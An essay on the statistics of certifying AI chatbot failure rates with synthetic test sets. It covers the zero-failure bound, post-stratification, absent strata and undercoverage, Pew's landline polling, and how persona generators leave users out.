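# Can synthetic evaluation sets certify how an AI model treats real users?

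## What a test set must show before it can certify a model

A synthetic evaluation set is a collection of test cases that a language model wrote, rather than cases written by people or collected from users. Developers use these sets to test other models before release because a model can write thousands of cases overnight, real conversations are often private, and published tests tend to leak into the training data of the models being tested. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found that 31.2% included at least some items generated by a language model. Only 17.1% drew any items at random, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

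These omissions matter most when a company uses a test result to make a promise about its customers. Suppose an online shop is about to start using a chatbot for customer support. The chatbot's maker has a second language model play the customer in 3,000 conversations about late parcels, refunds and double charges. Reviewers read every transcript and find no failures. The maker wants to tell the shop that the chatbot is safe for customers.

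The shop is fictional, but companies already make similar announcements. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, which take actions such as issuing refunds as well as answering questions. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, reports that agents from the voice-AI company ElevenLabs went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, "demonstrating robustness for enterprise deployment". Intercom, which makes the support agent Fin, presents its own AIUC-1 certificate as validation that its systems are "safe, resilient, and enterprise-ready". The certification also involves an outside audit and quarterly retests, so the test count is only part of the evidence. Still, neither announcement gives a failure rate or identifies the users that rate would describe.

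### Making "safe for customers" precise

The *target population* is all the real users, or real conversations, that a claim is about. Here it is every conversation the shop's customers will have with the chatbot over the coming year. A *stratum* is a group within that population defined by one or more attributes, such as conversations in Spanish or refund requests from customers over seventy. The *sampling frame* is the list or procedure that determines who can enter a sample. In a telephone poll, the frame is the directory, so a voter without a listed number cannot be interviewed. In the chatbot's test, the frame is the *generator*, which is the second language model together with its instructions and any filter that discards unsuitable output.

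Failure also needs a definition. Suppose the chatbot fails when it promises something the shop's policy forbids or discloses another customer's details. The *failure rate* is the share of conversations in a stated population in which it fails. The definition has to include the population because two people can run the same program and only one of them may keep hitting the input that breaks it (Zhao, 2026, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*). Software engineers use the term *operational profile* for a description of which demands occur and how often.

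A *certificate* is a statement that the failure rate in a named population is below a stated limit, at a stated confidence level. For the shop, it might be that fewer than 1 in 1,000 customer conversations fail, at 95% confidence.

The unit of counting (a reply, a conversation, a customer's whole year) deserves more care than it usually gets. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that fails all ten tests of each step in a dangerous four-step task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can certify that its risk of completing the task is at most 1% over as many as 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they can certify the same limit over only 10 attempts.

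### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the failure rate, and suppose that the n test conversations are independent random draws from the population. Each goes well with probability 1 − p, so all of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean run, set that probability to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With n = 3,000, the limit is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 tests would all pass less than 5% of the time.

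Medical statisticians call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule also works inside subgroups, such as one age band. If 60 of the chatbot's 3,000 conversations were in Spanish, the limit for Spanish is 3/60, or 5%, which is fifty times the overall limit. If none were in Spanish, n is zero, (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 for any p, and the limit is 100%.

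Independence is the assumption most likely to fail unnoticed. Generators tend to produce variations of the same scenario, and a chatbot that handles one version of a late-parcel complaint will probably handle the next. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the standard correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each family and ρ is the correlation within families. Suppose the maker wrote 120 scenarios and the generator produced 25 versions of each. With a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 3,000 conversations count as only about 880 and the limit rises to roughly 0.34%. Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula is only a rough guide. A run without failures also contains no variation from which to estimate ρ, so the maker has to get ρ from another source.

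### Whose failure rate is it?

The derivation assumed random draws from the population, but the 3,000 conversations came from the generator. The maker has therefore shown only that the chatbot fails in fewer than 0.1% of the conversations this generator would write.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) asked researchers to treat test questions as random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" pool, and to report a standard error for the observed score as an estimate of the average over the whole pool. For a perfect score on pass-or-fail questions, Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero, so a clean run needs the 3/n bound instead. NIST, the US standards agency, has since taken up the same idea in its *New Report* (February 2026), which separates benchmark accuracy, the score on the test's own questions, from generalized accuracy, the score across the wider pool of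 similar questions.

The larger pool is a useful fiction for a test that people wrote, but for a synthetic set it exists and consists of everything the generator would produce if left running. The maker can keep sampling from it as long as the budget lasts. Every extra thousand conversations will tighten the limit, but that limit applies only to the generator's pool, not to conversations with real users.

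Suppose that 5% of the shop's real conversations are in Portuguese, that the chatbot fails in a fifth of those, and that the generator writes only in English. The failure rate across all real conversations is then at least 1%, ten times the certified limit. The maker could run three million generated conversations without a failure, which would lower the 3/n limit to 0.0001%, but the chatbot would still fail in a fifth of the real conversations in Portuguese.

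Kaur states the general result that a clean run on draws from a test distribution Q places no upper limit on the harm rate under a deployment distribution P, unless some further assumption links the two. The proof puts all the failures in a region that Q hardly ever reaches and P nearly always reaches. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need a similar link to apply their audit's results to deployment. They call it the transport assumption and say explicitly that the audit does not test it.

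The two distributions need not be identical. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) shows how an evaluator can sample from one mixture of strata and reweight the results to describe another, as long as every stratum with weight in the target could be sampled, a condition called positivity. A generator that writes only English violates this condition for Portuguese speakers.

### Three kinds of synthetic set

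How believable the link is depends partly on how the maker produced the cases.

The simplest sets consist of generated prompts, each a single message to which the tested model replies. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes practitioners who build such sets to probe specific failure modes "under controlled distributions". The evaluator chooses the distribution without input from customers.

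Other sets use simulated users, where a language model plays the user over several turns, as in the shop's test. The cases are created during the test, because what the simulated customer writes in the fourth turn depends on what the chatbot replied in the third. Changing the chatbot therefore changes the conversations and the population that the 3/n limit describes. The tester also has to decide when a conversation is over. In Zhao's example of resolving a billing dispute, someone must decide in advance whether an escalation to a human, an abandoned chat or a turn limit counts as a failure.

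A developer can also start from real data by fitting a generative model to, say, 2,000 old support tickets and drawing new tickets from it, perhaps because privacy rules forbid sharing the originals. Unlike prompts written from scratch, these synthetic tickets are based on actual customers, but only on those who left a ticket, and drawing more tickets does not add more customers. Twenty thousand synthetic tickets would still be based on 2,000 real ones, so using a 3/n limit with n = 20,000 would greatly overstate how certain the results are for customers.

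### Four uses of a test

Whether a mismatch with real users matters depends on what the test is for.

A tester who is looking for faults should favour odd and difficult cases, however rarely they come up in use. Zhao calls this debug testing and contrasts it with acceptance testing, which checks whether the evidence supports a stated claim about risk in use. The number of faults a tester finds is a poor guide to that risk. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each surfaced, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that surfaces every five years.

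*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers can use the hostile prompts that a model wrote for a safety test to train the tested model against the failures they exposed. This is a sensible way to improve a chatbot, but it makes the same prompts less useful for certifying it. If the shop's supplier found 40 failures on a first run, trained on those conversations and then ran the same 3,000 again, a clean second run would partly be a test on training material, and the 3/n bound would not apply to it.

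Comparing two models places further demands on the test set. Because both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference in their scores question by question, which removes much of the noise caused by questions varying in difficulty. In Miller's worked example, about 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. A synthetic set that misrepresents customers can still rank two models correctly if the misrepresentation affects both equally, but sometimes it doesn't. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) reports both outcomes for systems that look up documents before answering. When only the look-up settings varied, generated questions ranked the systems much as human-labelled questions did. When the answering model varied, the ranking became unreliable, possibly because the style of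 the generated questions favoured certain models.

To certify a model, a test set must estimate its failure rate accurately as well as rank models in the right order. *STELLAR-E* (2026), a system that writes test sets for a chosen domain and language, came fairly close, with scores that differed from those on existing benchmarks by an average of +5.7%. The real data stayed slightly harder, especially for smaller models. These scores are quality grades from a model acting as judge, so they do not convert directly into failure rates. A difference of that size may be acceptable for choosing a product, but an error of even one percentage point in a failure rate is too large for certifying a limit of 0.1%.

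Certifying that a model's harm rate is below a limit takes relatively few cases, but making those cases representative is harder. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful response keep the chance of wrongly passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%, whereas detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% between two models, with 80% power, takes about 3,679 prompts for each. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the classic result from reliability engineering that 4,602 demands without a failure support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. This holds only if the procedure that judges the outcomes makes no mistakes and the tester selects each case with the same probability as it has in operational use. Engineers know that the second condition is hard to meet. *Deriving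 a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) starts from the problem that the profile of the tests may differ from the profile of actual use. That paper concerns protection systems, whose demands are much easier to list than the things people type into a chat window.

### Why one failure can outweigh 3,000 passes

Suppose the maker runs one more generated conversation, and the chatbot reads out another customer's address. That would disprove a claim that the chatbot never discloses customer data, even though a language model wrote the customer's lines and the chatbot had already passed 3,000 times. In Kaur's terms, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce such output by 1/ε, where ε is the probability of a false alarm. When failures are rare, a run without failures barely changes those odds.

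The maker might fall back on a claim about the failure rate, and a single failure is weaker evidence against that claim than it looks. One failure in 3,001 raises the 95% upper limit for the generator's pool only from 0.1% to about 0.16%. In some settings, a clean run is even stronger evidence than a run with one failure. When Kaur compares a harm rate of 1% with one of 0.5% on a test of 520 prompts, the clean run carries about 1.4 times as much evidence. The single failure still favours the lower rate, because a rate of 1% should produce about five failures. A generated failure may also come from a conversation that no customer would begin, and it would then have no bearing on the rate among customers.

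So a generated failure disproves some safety claims but not others. No finite number of passes can prove that the chatbot never fails, and passes alone cannot show that it rarely fails among customers. If the generator writes only English, the transcripts will look equally clean whether the chatbot serves Portuguese speakers well or badly. Because the evidence is equally likely in both cases, it cannot favour either, and running the test for longer does not change this. The maker needs information from outside the generator about how real customers behave, or must narrow the certificate to exclude customers the generator cannot represent.

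## How post-stratification works and why it cannot restore an absent stratum

The shop in the fictional example knows from its order records how many customers write in Portuguese, how many are over seventy and how many want refunds. The chatbot's maker does not have this information itself. If the 3,000 test conversations have the wrong mix of customers, the maker can use the shop's records to reweight the results after the test, so that each stratum counts in proportion to its known share of the population. Pollsters have used this method, called *post-stratification*, for decades.

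The method can repair a sample that has too few people from some group, but not a sample that has nobody from it.

### The estimator

To post-stratify, an analyst multiplies the failure rate observed in each stratum by that stratum's share of the population and adds up the results:

estimate = Σ Wₕ × ȳₕ

Here Wₕ is the share of real users in stratum h, and ȳₕ is the failure rate among test cases from that stratum.

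Suppose the shop's users fall into three strata. A makes up 60% of users, and the chatbot fails in 1% of their conversations. B makes up 30%, with a failure rate of 2%. C makes up the remaining 10%, with a failure rate of 20%. The true rate across all users is

0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.2%.

Now suppose the test has too few conversations from C. To keep chance out of the example, assume each stratum's failure rate is the same in the test as in real use.

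| Stratum | Share of users | Test conversations | Failures | Weight of each conversation | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2,300 | 23 | 0.78 | 18 |
| B | 30% | 600 | 12 | 1.5 | 18 |
| C | 10% | 100 | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| All | 100% | 3,000 | 55 | | 96 |

The raw failure rate is 55 in 3,000, or 1.8%, little more than half the true rate. Weighting raises it to 96 in 3,000, which matches the true rate of 3.2%. Each conversation from C counts three times because C accounts for a tenth of users but only a thirtieth of the test.

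A 2025 post in the blog series *Survey Statistics* explains that post-stratification works because the average over a whole population equals the average of its group averages, weighted by the size of each group. The analyst knows the sizes and estimates the group averages from the sample. The post cites a 1979 simulation by Holt and Smith in which post-stratification usually did much better than the plain sample average, though it did not always beat it. But the analyst needs the failure rate among all of C's users and has only the rate among those who entered the sample.

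Kolenikov (2016), in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*, writes the same estimator as a rule for weights. The analyst multiplies each respondent's starting weight by the population total of the respondent's stratum, then divides by the sum of the starting weights in that stratum. The strata must not overlap, and together they must cover the whole population. Kolenikov also advises having at least 50 respondents in each stratum, since fewer can produce large and unstable weights. Even with 50 conversations from C, the standard error of C's failure rate is about 5.7 percentage points. That alone gives the overall estimate a standard error of about 0.6 points, about six times the 0.1% limit that the maker hoped to certify.

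### Taking C out of the test

Suppose instead that the maker runs 2,400 conversations with users from A, 600 with users from B and none with users from C. The test set is 80% A and 20% B. It contains 24 failures from A and 12 from B, so the raw failure rate is 1.2%.

The post-stratification formula still has a term for C, which is 0.1 × ȳ_C. But ȳ_C is the number of failures among C's test conversations divided by the number of those conversations, or zero divided by zero. In Kolenikov's version, the analyst would have to spread C's population total over no respondents. Zhang (2018), in *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample*, accordingly describes the estimator as infeasible when the sample contains empty cells. (A *cell* is a stratum that the analyst uses for weighting, such as women aged 30 to 39.)

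One option is to drop C and rescale the other shares to add up to 100%. A then counts for two thirds and B for one third, and the estimate is 1.33%. Another option is to merge C with a neighbouring cell. Merging it with B means assuming that the chatbot fails C's users as often as B's, and gives an estimate of 1.4%. Both estimates are less than half the true rate.

The rescaled estimate is 1.33% whatever the mix of A and B in the test, so rescaling moved the estimate closer to the truth here only because the mix the maker chose gave a raw rate of 1.2%. If the maker had split the conversations evenly between A and B, the raw rate would have been 1.5%, and reweighting would have moved the estimate further from the truth.

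Running more conversations doesn't help either. The 95% confidence interval around 1.33% runs from about 0.9% to 1.8% with 3,000 conversations, and from about 1.29% to 1.38% with 300,000. The narrower interval looks more reliable, but neither contains 3.2%.

The shop's records show that the missing stratum, C, makes up 10% of users, but they contain no conversations between those users and the new chatbot. Zhang makes the general point that a second, properly drawn sample that records people's characteristics but not the outcome of interest can supply missing population shares, but it does not relax any of the assumptions that make the estimate valid.

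### How large the error is

Chen, Li and Wu (2023), in *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples*, give a short formula for the error. They are writing about samples such as volunteer web panels, where nobody designed or knows each person's chance of taking part. Let a be the share of the population that cannot enter the sample, μ_cov the average outcome among people who can, and μ_abs the average among people who cannot. The average for the whole population is

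μ = (1 − a) × μ_cov + a × μ_abs.

An estimator that uses only covered people, and has no other fault, will on average produce μ_cov. Its bias is the difference between that and the truth:

μ_cov − μ = μ_cov − (1 − a) × μ_cov − a × μ_abs = a × (μ_cov − μ_abs).

So the bias is the absent share times the difference between the covered and absent averages. In the shop's case, a is 0.1, μ_cov is 1.33% and μ_abs is 20%, so the bias is 0.1 × (1.33 − 20), or −1.87 percentage points, which matches the drop from 3.2% to 1.33%.

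The formula does not include the number of test conversations, which is why the larger test did not help. The sign of the bias depends on how the absent users fare. If the chatbot served them better than everyone else, the test would overstate the failure rate, and a certificate based on it would be conservative. If it served them equally well, there would be no bias, however many of them the test left out.

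Chen and colleagues say that when the absent share is small compared with the covered share, analysts may proceed as if everyone could have taken part. This is sensible advice for most surveys, where an error of 0.2 percentage points doesn't matter, but not for certifying rare failures. Suppose that 1% of users are absent, and that the chatbot fails them 20% of the time and never fails anyone else. The bias is then 0.2 points, twice the 0.1% limit that the maker wants to certify.

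### Why every user needs some chance of selection

Chen and colleagues cite a result from sampling theory showing that no estimator in a standard class of linear estimators can avoid this bias. These estimators multiply each sampled outcome by a weight and add up the products. The class contains an unbiased estimator of the population average if and only if every member of the population has a probability above zero of entering the sample. Hait's reweighting method also needs this condition, called positivity.

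Someone with a 1 in 100 chance of entering the sample can be given a weight of 100. If the survey were repeated many times, that person would appear in 1% of the samples and count as 100 people each time, so on average they would count as one person, as they should. Someone with no chance of entering the sample would count as zero on average, whatever weight they were given.

Nonlinear estimators don't help either. A test without C's users looks the same whether the chatbot fails 20% of their conversations or none, so any estimate based on it will have the same average in both cases. The true overall failure rates are 3.2% and 1.2%, so the estimate can't be right for both. An analyst can choose between them only by assuming something about C, for instance with a regression model that fills the empty cell from the others. Zhang writes that extending the sample's pattern to people with no chance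 of inclusion rests on subjective belief rather than empirical evidence.

In a conventional survey, positivity requires a complete sampling frame and no "hardcore nonrespondents", Chen and colleagues' term for people who are on the list but will never answer. Volunteer samples usually meet neither condition. A web panel's recruitment list is almost certainly incomplete, and anyone can decline to join.

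A chance only slightly above zero satisfies the theorem but is of little use to the maker. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 generated conversations resembles those of C's users. A test of 3,000 conversations will contain none of them about 97% of the time. If exactly one appears, the estimated failure rate for C will be 0% or 100%, depending on whether the model fails in that conversation, and the overall estimate will be 1.2% or 11.2%. C is therefore effectively an *absent stratum* in this test, even though its cases are possible.

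### Left out by chance or by rule

*Undercoverage* is the exclusion of part of the target population from the sampling frame. Whether it does harm depends largely on how people came to be excluded, and Chen and colleagues distinguish two cases.

In *stochastic undercoverage*, the omission is random. Their typical example is a researcher who recruits volunteers from the contact list of an earlier, large probability survey. Most of the population isn't on the list and cannot volunteer, but everyone had some chance of being on it because the earlier survey selected people at random. If each person had a 2% chance of being on the list, and people on the list have a 10% chance of volunteering, everyone started with a 0.2% chance of ending up in the sample. Positivity therefore holds and the standard methods work, although modelling the two steps together can be awkward.

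In *deterministic undercoverage*, a rule or circumstance shuts out whole kinds of people. For example, an online survey excludes everyone without internet access, however many times it is repeated. Chen and colleagues describe this with an accessibility score calculated from a person's characteristics. People who score at or below some cut-off have practically no chance of taking part. The standard methods can support conclusions about the people above the cut-off, if the analyst can identify them. Chen and colleagues say that extending the conclusions to everybody else risks "overstretching with unrealistic assumptions".

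If the shop invites 5,000 randomly chosen customers to try the chatbot, nearly all its customers will be left out by chance, but the test can still represent them as long as every kind of customer is sometimes willing to accept. If the shop puts the invitation only in its phone app, customers without the app are left out by rule. Even with ten times as many participants, this second test could not show how the chatbot treats customers who order only through the website.

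Many real cases are harder to classify. Chen and colleagues discuss a sample of shoppers recruited at local shopping centres over a certain period. They count it as stochastic undercoverage if the researcher is studying certain local shoppers and believes that each had a real chance of visiting one of the centres in that period. That belief is probably true for most consumers but false for someone who is housebound, and the researcher cannot tell this from the data because that person never appears in it. As a first step, Chen and colleagues recommend comparing the range of each characteristic in the sample with its range in a trustworthy reference survey. For example, the maker has found a gap if the shop's records include customers aged 90 and the oldest test user is 60.

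### Gaps inside a covered cell

That comparison reveals a gap only if the gap shows up in a recorded characteristic. An absent stratum can also be part of a cell that looks full, in which case it produces neither an empty row nor a division by zero.

A made-up survey of university alumni in Kolenikov's article shows a milder form of the problem. The university has 10,000 alumni who took bachelor's degrees in 2007. The survey samples 1,000 of them, 480 men and 520 women, and gets replies from 153 of the men and 261 of the women. Post-stratifying by year and degree gives every respondent in this cell a weight of about 24, so the cell adds up to 10,000. But the weighted data contain only about 3,700 men, while the original sample implies about 4,800, because the weighting corrects the cell's total without correcting its proportion of men and women.

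If no men had replied, the 261 women would have received larger weights, and the cell would still have added up to 10,000. The bias formula then gives the error within the cell as the share of its members who could not take part times the difference between those who could and those who could not. The total bias is the sum of these errors over all cells, each weighted by the cell's share of the population.

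Zhang finds that for such a gap to be harmless, inclusion in the sample must be uncorrelated with the outcome within each cell. Post-stratification will then give the right answer as the population grows large, even if some members of a cell have no chance of inclusion. So positivity is not strictly necessary for every question. Without it, though, the analyst depends on the absent members of a cell resembling the present ones, which may be true for one outcome but not another.

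Large surveys rarely post-stratify in the strict sense, which makes gaps easier to miss. Adjusting for age, sex, education, race and region together creates hundreds of combinations, many with few or no respondents. Most US statistical agencies therefore use *raking*, which adjusts the sample to match the population on one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until all the totals are close. Suppose the maker's test includes some Spanish speakers and some customers over seventy, but no Spanish speakers over seventy. Post-stratifying by language and age would stop at the empty combination, but raking would usually finish and match the shop's records for both language and age, even though the data included no Spanish speakers over seventy.

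### Polling by landline

American pollsters met this problem on a national scale when people began to give up their landlines. A poll that dialled only landline numbers could not reach households with only mobile phones. But no demographic cell was empty, because people of every age, race and level of education still had landlines, so pollsters weighted their samples to match the census on all three.

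*Assessing the Cell Phone Challenge to Survey Research in 2010* (Christian, Keeter and colleagues, 2010) cites government estimates that a quarter of US households had a mobile phone and no landline by late 2009. Among adults aged 25 to 29, the figure was 49%. People under 30 made up 22% of adults but only 7% of a typical landline sample. Weighting therefore had to count each young respondent about three times, but all of these respondents lived in homes with landlines.

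The researchers, who worked for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, took 11 surveys that had called both landlines and mobiles. They calculated the answer to each of 72 questions twice. The first calculation used only the landline interviews, weighted by sex, age, education, race and ethnicity, region and population density. The second used all the interviews, with the same weights plus an adjustment for the kinds of phone people had.

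The landline and combined versions differed by two percentage points or less on 43 of the 72 questions. On the other 29 they differed by three or more, and all of those differences were statistically significant. The largest was seven points, on desktop computer ownership, which was 65% in the landline version and 58% in the combined version. The average difference was 2.1 points. These errors were modest, but nearly all were in the direction that mobile-only respondents' answers would predict, so they were unlikely to cancel out. On voting intentions for the House of Representatives, the landline version had the Republicans ahead by 47% to 41%, and the combined version had the parties level at 44% each.

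A difference between two estimates does not show which is wrong. Christian and colleagues could compare both versions with government figures for four characteristics they had not used in the weighting.

| | Landline only | Landline and mobile | Government figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 61% | 52% | 55.1% |
| Owns home | 73% | 66% | 67.1% |
| Employed | 56% | 59% | 59.6% |
| Has health insurance | 83% | 80% | 82.8% |

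The combined version was closer to the government figures on three of the four. The exception was health insurance, where the government figure was a year old and coverage may have fallen since. The landline version had too many married people and homeowners even after weighting, presumably because people of a given age who keep a landline tend to be more settled than those who don't.

The midterm elections that November were a better test. In Pew's last poll before the vote, the landline interviews put the Republicans 12 points ahead among likely voters, and the combined interviews put them 6 points ahead. Pew Research Center's *Republican Vote Share Bigger in Landline-Only Surveys* (2010) gives the actual lead as about 7 points, with some votes still uncounted. Across three polls that autumn, the landline lead was on average 5.1 points larger than the combined one. Those polls interviewed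 3,504 likely voters by landline, enough for a margin of sampling error of two points on each party's share. That margin covered random error in sampling people with landlines, but not the error from leaving out people without them.

The same report shows the gap within a single cell, registered voters under 30. The landline interviews had the Democrats ahead by 4 points in this group, and the combined interviews had them ahead by 15. Weighting by age gives young voters their proper share of the electorate in both versions, but the landline version represents them only by those a landline poll could reach. If half of young voters were out of reach, the bias formula implies that the Democratic lead among them was about 22 points larger than among those within reach. This figure is rough because the landline samples included only 430 young voters.

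Some of the error came from people who had landlines. Adding only the mobile-only respondents to the landline interviews cut the average Republican lead from 12.7 points to 9.5. Adding the mobile interviews with people who had both kinds of phone cut it further, to 7.6. People with both favoured the Republicans by 12 points when interviewed by landline, but by only 5 when interviewed by mobile. Some of those interviewed by mobile were in the landline sampling frame but probably seldom answered their landlines, so a landline poll tended to miss them.

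### Why landline polls did well in 2008

Two years earlier, this had hardly seemed to matter. In the summer of 2008, Pew Research Center (2008) found Barack Obama leading John McCain by 48% to 40% in its combined landline and mobile sample and by 46% to 41% in the landline sample alone, and described the results as similar. That autumn it included mobile phones in all its election polls. According to Pew Research Center's *Calling Cell Phones In ’08 Pre-Election Polls* (2008), this had "at most a modest effect" on support for the candidates in most of the individual surveys, although a clear pattern appeared when the surveys were taken together. Averaged over six autumn polls, Obama's lead was 5.8 points in the landline samples and 8.2 in the combined ones. He won by a little over 7. The landline samples were therefore off by about a point and a half and the combined samples by about one,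 so a pollster who saved money by calling only landlines would have been nearly as accurate.

The two factors in the bias formula account for most of the change between 2008 and 2010. The absent share, mobile-only households, grew from nearly 18% of households in the government estimates available at the end of 2008 to 25% a year later. The effect of this growth is clearer over a longer period. In 2006, when mobile-only households were about half as common as in 2010, adding mobile-only respondents to landline samples changed the answers to 46 questions by an average of 0.7 points. In the 2010 analysis by Christian and colleagues, the same step changed answers by an average of 1.6 points. Although the questions were not identical, the error roughly doubled along with the share of mobile-only households.

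Growth in the absent share cannot explain the whole change in the election polls, however. Between 2008 and 2010 the share of mobile-only households rose by about two fifths, while the effect on the winning party's margin more than doubled. The other factor, the difference between the people landline polls reached and those they missed, must have grown as well. In early 2008 this difference was small after weighting for age. Keeter, Dimock and colleagues (2008), in *Costs and Benefits of Full Dual-Frame Telephone Survey Designs*, reported that mobile-only adults were far younger than other adults and much more likely to rent, but that leaving them out did not significantly bias either the national estimates or those for young people. A 25-year-old with a landline could stand in for one without, but by the autumn of 2010 this was no longer true of voting.

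The 2008 paper also looked at people with both a landline and a mobile. Of those Pew had reached by mobile, 54% said they could have been reached on their landline at that moment. Keeter and colleagues concluded that, with enough effort, a landline sample could reach the vast majority of people with both phones. That conclusion was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it soon stopped being true.

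Zhang explains why it is so hard for a pollster with only landline interviews to notice the change. An analyst can check that the weights add up to the population and that the estimated chances of inclusion add up to the sample size. But an analyst who assumes that everyone in a cell had the same chance will pass both checks, even if half the cell had no chance. A better check uses an extra characteristic whose true rate is known, such as marriage. If 61% of adults in the weighted landline sample are married, compared with 55% in the country, that is a warning sign. But an analyst who knows the marriage rate has good reason to use it in the weighting, and doing so removes the gap whether or not the voting figures improve.

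Even if the analyst reserves marital status as a check, they cannot tell from a surplus of married people how far off the vote estimate is. Pew could measure that error because it had also called mobile phones, at about twice the cost per interview.

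## How a generator leaves users out

A generator's sampling frame is the combined effect of its instructions, a language model and a set of filters. No document lists the users it can produce, so a tester can't check who is missing the way a pollster can check a telephone directory. The tester has to go through the pipeline and ask which users each step could exclude.

A developer usually starts by choosing attributes such as age and occupation and combining them into *personas* (descriptions of imaginary users). The developer then has a language model write messages in each persona's voice, filters out unsuitable results and grades the tested model's replies. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes in detail every step except grading, which its pipeline omits because it was built to make training data. The pipeline produced 743,010 personas and about 1.24 million conversations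 in 85 languages. Some choices that make good training data would spoil a test, but a test developer faces the same choices and could start from the same personas, which are public.

### Choosing and combining attributes

Doan and colleagues drew their personas from a hand-made grid of 177 countries, 599 sub-regions and 575 occupations, with ages from 18 to 80. They left out children because they considered it unethical to simulate them. The grid cannot produce an 84-year-old, however many personas the developers draw, so this is deterministic undercoverage. The gap is at least easy to spot, because the paper states the age limits.

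Other developers let a model choose the users. *ChatChecker* (2025), a framework for testing chatbots, gives a language model a description of the chatbot and asks it for diverse personas. "Standard" personas should be as close as possible to normal users, while "challenging" ones may struggle with language or technology. The prompt contains no data about who uses the chatbot, so the test contains whatever the model writes when asked for a normal user. If a fifth of the shop's customers write halting English, most of them will probably be represented by challenging personas, and their share of the test will depend on how many challenging personas the tester requests.

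A large test can also contain few kinds of user. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) has 64,698 graded conversations but only eight persona profiles, or about 8,000 conversations per profile. The profiles have names such as "tech_savvy", "budget_conscious" and "error_prone". Traits such as patience and assertiveness add some variety, but none of the eight names refers to a language, an age or a disability.

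A generator can also leave users out through the way it combines attributes. In early versions of PersonaFactory, occupations followed regional stereotypes, and the most common jobs among Swiss personas were watchmaker and software engineer. Doan and colleagues therefore draw occupation independently of region, which makes unusual combinations more likely, although the resulting mix matches no real country. Digital fluency still depends on the occupation's sector, and an automatic repair step corrects "implausibly low fluency for technical roles". The finished set would therefore not include a network engineer who is hopeless with chat apps, though such a person could easily exist. Only 7.9% of the finished personas have low digital fluency, and Doan and colleagues acknowledge that their personas are younger, better educated and more digitally fluent than a representative population.

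*ComPASS* (2026), a project on AI companions for social support, draws user attributes at random and applies rules to exclude implausible combinations. Its developers then checked all 100 test users by hand, partly for mismatched demographic attributes, and revised 43. Many of those revisions surely fixed real mistakes. But a retired surgeon who drives a taxi also looks like a mistake, so a rule meant to remove impossible people will usually remove some unusual ones too.

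### Writing the messages

PersonaFactory rewrites messages from existing conversations. About 58% of its conversations start from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs, and the rest start from synthetic data. The rewriting model keeps the request and changes only the style. In nearly half the corpus, the pipeline pairs requests with personas at random, so a Ugandan farmer persona may ask a question that an American student once typed, and nothing in the corpus shows what a Ugandan farmer would have asked.

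Developers can only partly control style. A language model judge found the persona's style in 67.1% of the rewritten conversations. Messages grew longer for personas who write at length but barely shrank for those who write briefly. One reason may be that a safeguard rejects any rewrite less than half as long as the original. This prevents the loss of details from the request, but it also makes it hard for the pipeline to produce a customer who types only "parcel where". When the pipeline started from a real log, rewriting slightly narrowed the range of styles.

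*VERA-MH* (2026), which tests mental-health chatbots with simulated users, ran into a similar problem. Its early simulated users wrote grammatical messages of several paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers could correct this because they knew how people really write to chatbots. They changed the instructions, and many simulated users now end the conversation in apparent frustration. A tester who has never read a message from a particular group can't check simulated messages in this way.

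### Filtering and grading

Filters that remove bad synthetic data also remove good data that resembles it. In PersonaFactory, a judge model scores each persona for coherence, plausibility and realism, and accepts about 95% of them. A later check on whole conversations passes only 79%. The pass rate is 82% for conversations that stayed in their original language and 75% for those switched to the persona's own language, so the check removes a larger share of the conversations meant to broaden the corpus.

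That later check also rejects conversations in which the assistant's reply is incoherent or does not address the request. This makes sense for training data, because a model shouldn't learn from bad replies. In a test set, it would remove the failures the test is meant to count. If the shop's chatbot gave incoherent replies in a fifth of Portuguese conversations and the check caught them all, the test set would show no incoherent replies in Portuguese.

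Auditing the conversations a generator keeps can't show how many realistic users its checks removed. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) describes a corpus that keeps a conversation only if it passes six checks, two of which test whether the simulated user stayed consistent with its persona. Human reviewers approved 98% of the 1,240 retained conversations they examined. But real customers contradict themselves, for instance by claiming never to have ordered before and then complaining about their last order, and the reviewers did not see any conversations discarded for such contradictions.

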